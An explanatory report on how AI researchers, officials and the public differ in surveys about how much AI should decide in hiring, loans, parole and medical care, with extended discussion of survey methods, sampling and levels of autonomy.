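# How AI researchers, officials and the public differ on how much machines should decide

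## What surveys of machine autonomy measure

Employers, lenders, hospitals, courts and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make decisions about people, and sometimes leave the decision to the machine. Pollsters and academics have asked how much machines should decide, surveying AI researchers, the general public, and the government officials who write the rules and run many of the systems. The groups' answers differ, partly because they disagree and partly because the surveys differ in whom they asked, what they asked and when.

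Surveys also cover some groups far more than others. AI SHARE, a database of English-language survey questions about AI, covers 218 studies from 2014 to 2023, and 189 of them surveyed the public. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) used the database to review the field in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* and found that the overwhelming majority of studies look at US adults as a whole rather than smaller groups such as policymakers.

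### Consequential decisions and levels of autonomy

A consequential decision is one that substantially affects someone's life. The usual examples are hiring, lending, parole, medical priority and the use of force. Lawmakers have also begun to use the phrase, in a narrower sense. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, applies it to decisions about access to education, jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and essential government services, but not to parole or the use of force. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

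The Colorado law covers a machine whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people, even if the machine decides nothing itself. Survey questions also need to specify what the machine does, because "using AI in hiring" could mean almost any division of labour between a person and a machine. The level of autonomy is how much the machine does without a person, and four levels cover most cases.

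Suppose a haulage firm uses an AI system to help fill one dispatcher vacancy, and 300 people apply. If the system only advises, it ranks the applications and highlights the top ten, but the manager can read as many as she likes and chooses whom to hire. If it acts after approval, it picks one applicant and drafts the offer and the 299 rejections, but sends nothing until the manager agrees. If it acts under supervision, it sends the letters itself while she watches a log and can withdraw the offer. If she is away that week, the hire goes ahead. If it decides alone, it sends the letters and nobody checks the individual case.

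The final say is the authority to make a decision that takes effect without another's approval. The manager keeps it as long as the system advises or waits for her approval. She loses it once the system acts under her supervision, even though she can still undo what it did. In practice the distinction is less sharp, because a manager who approves every recommendation after two seconds has the final say in little more than name. The Colorado legislators tried to address this by defining "meaningful human review" to require that the reviewer have the authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence, have training, and not default to the system's output. A survey respondent who hears that "a human approves the decision" could be picturing a manager who reviews each recommendation or one who approves them all automatically.

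Engineers have used scales like this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978 for controlling undersea equipment remotely, through the levels of driving automation, to today's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by acting in software or in the world). Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) pointed out that automation can apply separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The haulage firm, for example, could fully automate collecting applications but leave the choice among them entirely to people. The four levels above are close to those in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue whose scale runs from pure assistance to "human-out-of-the-loop".

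The same label can mean different things on different scales, which makes surveys harder to compare. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one scale on which the AI is the "consultant" and does substantive work only when a person calls on it. On another, the user is the "consultant", and the AI leads the work and asks the user for advice. The second usage comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), whose five levels describe the user as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The label "approver" can also mislead, because the agent turns to an approver only when it hits a problem it cannot resolve or a risk that someone has specified in advance.

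A more basic objection, made by Shneiderman (2020) in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, is that a single scale wrongly treats more automation as less human control, when a designer can aim for a lot of both. For example, a hiring system might run without interruption on criteria that the manager wrote and can inspect or change at any time. This seems right, so a respondent who asks for more human control is not necessarily asking for less automation. The four levels are still useful because most survey questions are even cruder. By Dreksler and colleagues' count, the majority ask about AI in general.

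Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a choice developers make separately from how capable the system is. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. A survey respondent can therefore think highly of a machine's ability and still want it only to advise.

### Five questions that sound alike

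Surveys of machine autonomy ask about at least five different things, and news reports often run them together.

A forecast concerns what AI will be able to do, such as whether it will ever choose staff as well as a good manager. Questions about how well AI does a job today also belong in this category, because they concern ability rather than permission. Trust is a readiness to rely on a system or on the people who run it. Personal willingness is whether respondents would let a machine make decisions about them. Approval is whether they find it acceptable for a company or a government to use the machine on other people. Support for a rule is a view about what the law should require, allow or forbid.

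One person can say yes to some of these and no to others without contradiction. The invented respondent below answers five questions about AI that decides alone whom a company hires.

| Kind of question | Question | Answer | Her reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Will AI choose staff as well as a good manager within ten years? | Yes | Most managers are not very good at it |
| Trust | Would you rely on the hiring systems that companies use now? | No | One of them turned down a colleague over a career break |
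| Personal willingness | Would you apply for a job if AI alone made the choice? | Yes | She needs the work and interviews badly |
| Approval | Is it acceptable for companies to choose staff this way? | No | People with unusual careers would have nobody to appeal to |
| Support for a rule | Should the law ban it? | No | Firms would evade a ban, and she would prefer a right of appeal |

Even if every AI researcher and every member of the public shared her views, a pollster who asked the researchers the forecast question and the public the approval question would get 100% yes from the researchers and 0% from the public.

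Survey questions often combine several of the five. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asked people whether they expect AI to someday become good enough that they would trust it with important decisions in their own lives. This combines a forecast with questions about trust and personal willingness. Someone might answer "no" because they expect the technology to stall, or because they would turn down even a perfect machine. The question also doesn't specify whether the AI would advise or act, and it doesn't cover what respondents would accept for other people.

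Answers to one kind of question are a poor guide to the others. Dreksler and colleagues warn that someone who supports a use of AI does not necessarily intend to use it, and that opposition does not clearly predict what a person will do at work or in politics. The surveys provide little evidence of how attitudes relate to behaviour. In the AI SHARE studies of the public, 88% of the questions are about what people know or believe, and only 7% are about behaviour.

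### Who answers for each group

No register of AI researchers exists, so survey teams build their own, usually from the names of people who have published at AI conferences or posted papers on arXiv, a public online archive. Pew and University College London have both surveyed AI researchers. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew's McClain, Kennedy and colleagues listed 8,377 authors and presenters from 21 conferences and found email addresses for 7,933. After a slow initial response, they offered a $25 gift card. The survey was completed by 1,013 people, a response rate of 12%, and 6,850 never opened it.

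A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who answer differ from those who don't, but the error can then be large. Suppose 50% of the 12% who answered would let AI make a particular decision, against 40% of the 88% who did not answer. The true share among everyone invited is then 0.12 × 50 + 0.88 × 40, or about 41%, so the survey's figure is nine points too high. In surveys of the public, pollsters can partly correct for this by giving more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups. Nobody knows the true make-up of the AI research community, so McClain and colleagues left their expert results unweighted and describe them as representing only those who responded.

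The wording of an invitation can also affect who responds. McClain and colleagues rewrote theirs to stress the importance of the topic, which may have drawn in people with strong views. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI could have experiences, told researchers only that the questions were about AI. That guards against one kind of self-selection, but only 6.2% of those who received the invitation ended up in the sample.

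Author lists also miss people who do not publish, many of whom work at companies. Of Pew's experts, 66% worked at universities and 21% (roughly 210 people) at private businesses. Those businesses could be of any kind, so the number of experts who build the most advanced systems is unknown and probably small. Students made up 40% of the sample. The balance between sectors matters because experts' views differed by sector. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies.

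The choice of whom to survey can shape the result. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 that drew on several lists, including the participants of a conference on the philosophy of AI, the members of a Greek professional association and the 100 most cited authors in the field. A headline could describe all of these people as "AI experts", although the conference participants were mostly theorists, often sceptical of claims that progress would be easy.

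"Officials" is an even looser label. It can mean local officials, who buy systems; legislators, who vote on the rules; civil servants, who work with the output; or military officers, who may have to rely on it in combat. These groups are not interchangeable. A survey of city officials is weak evidence about a national parliament, and officers on a staff college course are not a representative sample of the armed forces. Officials may also give their employer's position instead of their own, and a busy legislator may hand the questionnaire to an assistant. Surveys of experts do not solve these problems. Only 2% of Pew's experts, about 20 people, worked in government, too few for McClain and colleagues to report separately.

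The best surveys of the public use a probability sample, which is drawn at random from a known population. Pew recruits its standing panel by writing to random home addresses. In August 2024 it invited 5,961 panel members to answer questions about AI, and 5,410 (91%) did. That rate overstates participation because many people had already dropped out. About 11% of those whom Pew first approached answered the recruitment survey, 73% of those agreed to join, and 40% of the joiners were still active. Multiplying the four rates gives a cumulative response rate of about 3%. McClain and colleagues then weighted the answers to match the population on age, education, race, party and other traits, including how often people use the internet. Weighting helps a good deal, but it cannot correct for differences in outlook between people who join survey panels and otherwise similar people who do not.

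An opt-in sample consists of volunteers, usually people who have signed up to a website that pays them to take surveys. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* recruited 825 US adults this way and matched them to the population on sex, age, ethnicity and politics. People who take online surveys for money are probably more at ease with computers than other people, which could skew a study of attitudes to AI. Most research on the public uses samples like this or weaker ones. Among 112 studies in AI SHARE with information on sampling, 18% used probability samples, 39% used online samples with some quota or adjustment, and 43% used online samples with neither.

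### Measuring a gap

A gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of two groups that give the same answer to the same question. If 60% of researchers and 35% of the public say yes, the gap is 25 points. The cleanest way to measure a gap is a paired survey, in which the same team asks both groups the same questions. Pew's survey is the leading example, with margins of sampling error of 1.6 points for the public and 3.1 for the experts. Together these give a margin of about 3.5 points for the gap (the square root of 1.6² + 3.1²). A smaller gap could easily be due to chance, and the margin doesn't include any bias caused by people refusing to take part.

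"Not sure" answers can distort the gap between experts and the public even in a paired survey, because the public gives more of them. McClain and colleagues asked whether AI today would do better or worse than the people whose job it is to make a hiring decision. Among the public, 51% said "worse", compared with 55% of the experts, so the experts look slightly more sceptical. But 22% of the public were unsure, against 8% of the experts. Among those who gave a definite view, about 66% of the public and 60% of the experts said "worse", which makes the public look more sceptical. Both calculations are valid, but the second leaves out people without an opinion, so a comparison is hard to interpret unless it gives the unsure share for both groups.

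Surveys taken at different times are hard to compare because opinion can move quickly. The share of US adults who told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. Comparing a survey of researchers from the first date with a survey of the public from the second could have misstated the gap between them by 14 points. In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that they knew of no comprehensive, long-running survey of American attitudes to AI that would let analysts correct for such shifts. They add that changing a question's terms or time horizon can also change the answers a lot. Pew ran both halves of its paired survey between August and October 2024, so the dates match. But AI systems have improved a great deal since then, and answers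 about what AI can do "today" describe the systems of that time.

AI researchers work all over the world, while most polls of the public cover one country, and people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States or Britain. Comparing researchers worldwide with the American public therefore mixes the effects of profession and nationality. Brian Kennedy, one of the Pew researchers, explained in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* that this is why the team surveyed only experts living in the United States. Even so, men made up 74% of Pew's experts, and in both samples men expected more good from AI than women did, so part of any gap between researchers and the public may be due to gender.

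## The public accepts AI assistance but wants people to decide

Many people who use AI every day would not let it decide who gets a job or a loan. These attitudes are compatible. Suppose a bank's AI system predicts defaults better than its loan officers do. A customer may want the officers to use the system and still want one of them to make the decision. If the bank turns her down because of a debt owed by someone with the same name, an officer can listen to her, look at the file again and change the answer. If he refuses for a bad reason, his manager can discipline him and a court can question him. If the software makes the decision, nobody can discipline it, and although the bank's executives may answer for how well it works overall, they have never seen her file and can't explain the refusal.

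In its strongest form, the public's position is that AI can assist, but a person should be answerable for each decision about a person. This position doesn't depend on AI being bad at the job. But officers who can overrule an accurate system will sometimes overrule it when it is right, and anyone who holds the position has to accept some of those mistakes.

Hardly anyone polled wants AI to decide alone, but the evidence that the public accepts AI assistance is much weaker. In polls on specific decisions about people, roughly half of respondents don't want AI even to help.

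### Hiring, loans, college places, parole and medical priority

The most direct evidence comes from the National AI Opinion Monitor, a series of surveys led by researchers at Rutgers University. Between July 5 and August 1, 2026, they asked 5,154 US adults about AI's role in five decisions: hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. For each one, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision, according to the Rutgers report *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. Between 45% and 54% wanted no AI use at all. The share who would let AI assist but not decide was 34% for hiring and 26% for parole.

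For hiring and parole, "no use" was a more common answer than "assistance only". Even counting the people who would let AI decide, fewer than 44% accepted any role for it in hiring, and fewer than 36% in parole. A large minority of the public, not a majority, therefore accepts AI assistance with these decisions. The parole figures add up to less than 90%, so more than a tenth of respondents gave some other answer, such as "not sure".

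Respondents opted in to the survey. The survey company PureSpectrum filled quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region, and the researchers then weighted the answers on those traits and on education, internet use and whether people live in cities, suburbs or the countryside. If people who take online surveys are more at ease with technology than the public as a whole, even after weighting, true acceptance is lower than these figures suggest.

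Respondents agreed far more about disclosure. Some 76% said employers should disclose when they use AI to evaluate workers or applicants. The same share said so of companies making decisions about customers, and 77% of schools evaluating students. Fewer than 6% disagreed with any of these. This fits the idea of answerability, since a rejected applicant can hardly challenge AI's part in the decision if she doesn't know it was used. Respondents also preferred strict regulation of AI to minimal regulation, by 59% to 25%. Most Democrats and most Republicans favoured strict regulation, although the two parties have swapped places since 2024 on which has more confidence in AI.

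Assistance is much more popular in medicine, at least for one task. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans to imagine that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% would prefer to rely on a combination of AI and a human, 14% on a human alone and 3% on AI alone. Reading a scan differs from ranking patients for surgery because the scan has a right answer and nobody loses a place in the queue. The question also asked people to assume the tool worked well, which the Monitor's questions apparently did not.

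Some of the 81% may want a doctor to be answerable for the diagnosis, while others may simply want accuracy and think that two readers catch more tumours than one. "A combination" also leaves open whether the doctor or the machine should have the final say when they disagree.

### Decisions for oneself

For tasks that don't involve decisions about other people, acceptance of AI varies a lot. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) found that the 2,500 adults surveyed in March 2026 tended to be comfortable with AI doing impersonal or boring things, such as proofreading and searching online. They were less comfortable with AI diagnosing illness, doing their taxes, handling their finances or driving their taxi. Age made only a slight difference. The first round of the Monitor, in late 2024, had found a similar pattern. Rutgers University's *Survey Reveals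 Concerns and Adoption Trends Around AI's Rising Influence* reports that 48% supported AI doing household chores, while 57% disapproved of it performing surgery and 53% of it driving vehicles. Driving a taxi doesn't involve judging anyone, so people must also care about what happens if the machine makes a mistake.

People might take risks for themselves that they would not impose on others. YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30 say they have had an ongoing personal friendship with an AI chatbot* covers several tasks that AI might do for respondents without human oversight, and Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults in February how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. The table compares their results with those of the two surveys above.

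| Survey | What AI would do | Kind of question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutgers University | Make the final call on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority | Approval | Under 10% would allow it, for each decision |
| YouGov | Decide whether the respondent gets a mortgage or loan | Personal willingness | 25% definitely or probably willing |
| YouGov | Negotiate the price of a major purchase for the respondent | Personal willingness | 28% definitely or probably willing |
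| Pew Research Center | Drive the car the respondent is in | Personal willingness | 23% at least somewhat comfortable |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Read medical scans alone, if proven more accurate than a human | Personal willingness | 3% prefer this |

Loans offer the closest comparison. A quarter of YouGov's respondents would let AI decide on their own application, while fewer than a tenth of the Monitor's would let it have the final say on loans in general. This may reflect greater tolerance for risks to oneself, but the wording of the questions could account for much of the difference. The Monitor's respondents could choose assistance as a middle option, and YouGov's could say "probably", so a lukewarm person would count against AI deciding in the Monitor's survey and for it in YouGov's. Most people decline even where only their own interests are at stake. Negotiating a purchase tied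 with handling phone calls and messages as the most popular task on YouGov's list.

People who use AI more often are more willing to let it act for them. Among people who use AI tools at least daily, 52% would let AI negotiate a major purchase without oversight, compared with 8% of those who never use them. A single survey can't show whether experience builds confidence in AI or confident people are more likely to take it up.

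People also delegate more in practice than these answers suggest. In a Morning Consult poll of 1,501 US adults in late May 2026, more than a quarter had acted on an AI answer without checking it in the past week, according to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). Although the AI formally only advised them, they were in much the same position as the manager who approves every recommendation after two seconds. Many of the AI answers may have concerned minor matters, such as recipes or train times.

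### Agents that ask first

AI agents make the question more practical because they can book a flight or send money themselves. In the sixth round of its Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public views on how AI should develop, asked more than a thousand people around the world about agents. Some questions concerned high-stakes settings, such as handling money, suggesting medical actions or organising a family's logistics. Around eight in ten people preferred a system that asks permission before acting, even if that makes it slower, according to the project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*. Of the four levels of autonomy, they chose the one where an agent acts after approval. This is better evidence than answers to a question that offers human control without mentioning any drawback.

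Three-quarters of participants also thought automatic refunds for financial errors caused by AI were very important, and among people who use AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it makes an error. Although the user has the final say over each payment, most participants placed the main responsibility for mistakes on the builders of the system rather than on its users or on regulators. That seems reasonable, because a user who approves a payment to her plumber has not agreed to let the agent send it to somebody else.

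Trust varied by region. In Asia, about a third of participants generally trusted AI companies, and confidence in government was lower. Europeans tended to trust public institutions and regulation more than AI companies. Participants from Africa and the Middle East tended to have moderate trust in AI and a strong desire for human oversight. These patterns are rough, because if a thousand people divide evenly among five regions, each regional figure has a margin of error of about seven points even with perfect random sampling.

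More than a third of participants (38%) agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives, which seems to contradict the other results. But the question was mainly about ability, so someone with a low opinion of politicians could agree without approving of AI replacing them. Participants trusted chatbots more than politicians or civil servants, though less than family doctors.

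### AI in parliament

For *Democracy by algorithm*, the political scientists Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) surveyed online panels in the UK and Japan in November 2024. They asked how much people would support two uses of AI in politics over the next few years: helping elected members to decide well, and "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians". Answers ran from 1 (do not support at all) to 5 (support completely).

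In the UK, average support was 2.12 for AI that assists and 1.40 for AI that decides. In Japan, it was 2.48 and 2.21. All four averages are below the midpoint, so neither public supported even assistance on average. Almost half of the British respondents did not support assistance at all, and nearly four in five rejected AI decision-making outright. The mention of robots probably lowered support.

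Britain and Japan differ most in how much the machine's role matters. Average support was 0.72 points lower in Britain and 0.27 points lower in Japan when AI would decide rather than assist. Pickering and colleagues point to a longer acceptance of robots and automation in Japan and to greater anxiety about AI in Britain. Differences in how people in each country use rating scales could also explain part of the gap. Right-leaning respondents in Britain were more supportive of both uses, while ideology had no significant effect in Japan. In both countries, people who trusted the government more were more open to AI assisting politicians.

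These averages exclude anyone who answered "don't know" or skipped a question that the analysis needed, which reduced the British sample from 1,322 to 990 and the Japanese one from 2,611 to 2,117. The excluded quarter of British respondents may well be people who had not thought about AI in parliament before.

### What "human control" means to pollsters

Majorities are largest when pollsters ask about human control in general. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 US adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research on September 24–28, 2026. The survey used a probability sample, so it is stronger evidence about the whole population than the Monitor. About eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. However, respondents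 rated each priority separately and didn't have to choose between them, and about as many gave the same rating to protecting workers.

The phrase is also ambiguous. It could mean that a loan officer reviews each application, or that engineers can stop a powerful system that has begun to act against their wishes. The second meaning was in the news that autumn. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30 after warnings about rogue AI agents, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026), published earlier that month, also found that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own, and that they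 would rather slow AI development than stop it.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. When given four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Americans appear willing to accept slower development for the sake of safety. But these questions were about how companies build AI, so the answers are little evidence of who the public thinks should decide on parole.

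The same goes for a figure from the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for stronger regulation of AI. In June 2026 it surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels, and 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, while 6% disagreed and 9% were unsure. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) acknowledges that the item specified no mechanism. Respondents could only agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and it is hard to think of a reason to oppose an off switch with no stated drawback. When the institute instead made people choose between stricter and lighter approaches to federal oversight, support for the stricter one was lower but still a clear majority, ranging from 62% to 78%. A voter could also want an off switch without objecting to machines making the decisions, since a bank could put one on a system that approves and refuses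 every loan by itself.

### Why people want a person to decide

Polls mostly record what people want, so their reasons have to be inferred from other answers and from interviews. Many people doubt that AI can make good decisions. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of Americans thought generative AI systems (those that produce text, images and the like) make the right decisions without human supervision, 25.6% thought these systems can tell true from false, and 20.2% thought they can tell right from wrong. Gallup (2026) found that only 29% of Americans said AI performs better than people even at helping students with homework, which chatbots now do routinely.

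Others distrust the people behind the systems. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who feels this way might reject an accurate hiring system because she thinks its owners will change the criteria to suit themselves.

Some people also feel powerless over AI. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who took part in the AP-NORC survey, expected self-driving trucks to take jobs, including his own. He said of AI's future, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) also connects wariness of AI with a wish to be in control when life seems unpredictable. For people with this concern, a better machine might make things worse, since firms would have more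 reason to use it.

Researchers make the argument from accountability more than respondents do. Pickering and colleagues argue that parliaments need a chain of responsibility that voters can follow from a decision back to a person they elected. Their survey offers some indirect support. People who thought AI had many beneficial applications were more favourable to AI both assisting and deciding in parliament, but the link was much stronger for assisting. In Britain, each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived benefit went with 0.23 points more support for AI that assists and 0.08 more for AI that decides. The Japanese figures were 0.18 and 0.07. By this estimate, an otherwise average Briton who gave AI's benefits the highest rating would score about 1.6 out of 5 on support for letting it decide. Evidently, few people who are enthusiastic about AI support letting it decide, though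 a correlation can't show what would happen if AI's reputation improved.

### Whether respondents know enough

A common objection is that most people know too little about AI for their answers to guide policy. They may be thinking of films (Theusch mentioned *The Terminator*) or of a chatbot that once gave them a wrong answer, and a system that screens job applications is nothing like either.

The Monitor offers some evidence for this. It asked respondents to judge whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate. The average score was 48%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, yet 59% of respondents said they understood the basics of how AI works. Among daily users, 82% said so, but their average score was only 49%.

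Comparing these poor scores with a coin flip is fair only if everyone had to choose between "accurate" and "inaccurate". If respondents could answer "don't know", a score of 48% might reflect many such answers and few mistakes. Popular misconceptions can also pull a score below what guessing would give, so a different 12 statements could have produced a different average. More importantly, a low average doesn't show that ignorance causes the reluctance. That explanation would require high scorers to be more willing to let AI decide. If ignorance is a reason to dismiss a refusal to let AI choose employees, it is equally a reason to dismiss the enthusiasm of a daily user who scored 49%.

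Evidence on how knowledge affects these views is limited and mixed. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that adults who knew more about current AI capabilities were more likely to support stronger regulation. In the parliamentary survey, people who said they knew how AI could help them were more open to AI making decisions. But university graduates in both countries were less open to it than other people with similar attitudes to AI. British graduates were also more favourable to AI that assists, so they distinguished more sharply than everyone else between AI that assists and AI that decides.

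How much people's knowledge of AI matters also depends on why they refuse it. Someone who opposes AI in hiring because she thinks it picks worse employees is making a factual claim that could be wrong. But if she opposes it because she wants a person to be accountable for the decision, she needs to know little about how the system works, much as a patient can insist on giving consent to an operation without knowing any surgery.

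## AI researchers expect to delegate more, and disagree among themselves

AI researchers are far more likely than the public to expect that they will one day let a machine make important decisions for them. The best evidence is Pew's paired survey of US adults and AI experts from 2024, in which McClain and colleagues asked whether AI would ever reach a point where respondents would trust it to make such decisions. Among the experts, 51% said yes, 33% said no and 15% were not sure, compared with 13%, 63% and 23% of the public.

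The question was about respondents' own lives. Pew asked neither group about handing over hiring or parole decisions, so the answers don't show that half of AI experts would do so.

### How large the gap is

The gap in "yes" answers is 38 points. The two margins of sampling error combine to about 3.5 points, which puts the gap between roughly 34 and 42.

That range doesn't account for any bias from who chose to answer. The experts' margin of error assumes that the 12% who took part were a random sample, but they volunteered. If twice as many experts of the same kind had volunteered, the margin would have been smaller, but any bias would have stayed the same.

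If 29% of the people in the other 88% would have said yes, the share for the whole list would be 0.12 × 51 + 0.88 × 29, or about 32%, and the gap would be half as large. For the gap to disappear, only about 8% of them could have said yes, which is hard to believe because it would make them more distrustful of AI than the public. Experts and the public almost certainly differ on this question, but the size of the gap is much less certain than the margin suggests.

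### Driving, loans and parole

Pew also asked whether AI today would do better, worse or about the same as the people whose job it is to do various tasks. The table shows the answers for five of these tasks. The remaining respondents mostly said "about the same" or "not sure".

| Task | Experts: AI better | Public: AI better | Gap (points) | Experts: AI worse | Public: AI worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
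| Drive someone somewhere | 51% | 19% | 32 | 26% | 37% |
| Decide who gets a loan | 41% | 19% | 22 | 31% | 39% |
| Make a medical diagnosis | 41% | 26% | 15 | 31% | 33% |
| Decide who gets parole | 20% | 10% | 10 | 48% | 49% |
| Make a hiring decision | 19% | 11% | 8 | 55% | 51% |

Experts doubted AI's ability to make some decisions. On hiring and parole, about half of each group thought AI would do worse than people, and no more than a fifth of either group thought it would do better. Loans are the exception among decisions about people, probably in part because a lender can see whether a borrower repays, whereas people disagree about what makes a good employee.

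On diagnosis, experts were 15 points more likely than the public to say that AI would do better, but the two groups were almost equally likely to say that it would do worse. Most of the difference comes from the 26% of the public who were not sure, compared with 9% of experts. The groups do disagree about driving, where the public was also 11 points more likely to say that AI would do worse.

As many experts thought AI was already better at driving as expected to trust it eventually with important decisions. On the other four tasks, fewer thought it was already better, so many of those who expected to trust it were presumably counting on further progress. But experts were split on how AI would affect the criminal justice system over the next 20 years, with 32% expecting a positive effect and 31% a negative one. The public was more pessimistic, at 18% and 32%, and more than a quarter were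 unsure.

### More hope, similar fears

Experts and the public differ more about AI's benefits than about its dangers. In Pew's survey, 56% of experts but 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%. Yet 55% of each group were extremely or very concerned about bias in decisions made by AI, and 57% of experts and 55% of the public wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. On regulation, 56% of experts and 58% of the public worried more that the government would do too little than that it would go too far.

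There are exceptions. The public was much more concerned than experts about job losses (56% against 25%), and more of the public thought AI was extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans (35% against 20%).

A larger survey from University College London found much the same pattern. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers given in June and July 2024 by 4,260 researchers in at least 92 countries. They compared some of these with answers that members of the UK public gave to the Office for National Statistics in 2023.

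| View of AI | Researchers | UK public |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |

When the two groups picked harms from a list, they chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less social interaction.

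This comparison is looser than Pew's because the two surveys were months apart and only 11% of the researchers who named a country worked in the UK. The small UK share matters less because O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between the UK researchers and the others on any major issue. But only 7.6% of the people invited responded, and the team assumes that some of them took part because the subject interested them.

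The team also asked researchers to write down what worried them most about AI. Only 1.9% of the answers were about a lack of human oversight. One respondent feared "widespread delegation of important decision-making to AI algorithms with little human involvement". Some other answers raised related worries. About 4% of all answers were about whether AI would stay aligned with human values and under human control, and 3% were about blind trust or careless use, including using AI to predict crime. Together, these categories made up less than 9% of answers, even assuming no overlap.

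The figure suggests that few researchers in 2024 saw machines deciding alone as the main problem with AI. Researchers may still care about oversight, because each person could name only one worry, and even the most common, malicious use, came up in only 10.6% of answers. For example, a researcher who worries most about fraud may still insist that a judge decide who gets parole.

Two-thirds of the researchers also agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. This is a form of accountability, but it differs from having a loan officer who can explain a particular refusal.

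### Researchers with mixed feelings

To find people who expect AI to do both a great deal of good and a great deal of harm, Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) sorted 2,352 AI scientists, and a sample of the public, into profiles by the risks and benefits they saw. An average of optimists and pessimists would not reveal such people. The table gives the share in each profile, as O’Donovan and colleagues report them.

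| Profile | Risks and benefits seen | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | High risks, high benefits | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | Middling on both | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | Low risks, high benefits | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | High risks, low benefits | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | Low risks, low benefits | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Scientists were almost five times as likely as the public to be simply positive. But twice as many scientists were ambivalent as positive, so most who saw high benefits also saw high risks.

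The exact shares depend on the method. An earlier analysis of the same scientists, *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022), put 41% in the ambivalent group but 21% in the sceptical one, more than twice the later figure. Both analyses used a statistical model to group people with similar answers, and the boundaries between groups can vary with the model. Both found that about four in ten scientists are ambivalent, so that finding looks solid, but the share of sceptics looks uncertain.

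Scientists and the public rated the likelihood of various effects of AI from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain). The public's ratings came from a 2020 survey of 2,700 US adults, analysed in *Whose AI?* by Bao, Krause and colleagues, and the scientists answered in the spring of 2022. Scientists thought AI was more likely to strengthen the US economy, rating this 5.2 on average against the public's 3.7. The two groups rated the risks almost the same. Scientists gave 5.2 and the public 5.1 to the likelihood that AI would give some people too much power, and both gave 4.6 to the likelihood that it would threaten personal liberties.

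Scientists gave an average rating of 4.0, the midpoint of the scale, to the idea that AI would reduce bias in human decisions. This was the lowest of their five ratings for benefits and only slightly above the public's 3.6. The question bears directly on hiring and parole, where people often argue for AI on the grounds that human decision-makers are prejudiced.

### Divisions by gender, employer and outlook

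Among Pew's experts, trust in AI differs more by gender than by any other characteristic for which the survey reports figures. McClain and colleagues found that 58% of male experts but only 30% of female experts expected ever to trust AI with important decisions, compared with 18% of men and 9% of women in the public. The expert sample included about 210 women, so the 28-point gap among experts has a margin of error of roughly seven points and is unlikely to be due to chance.

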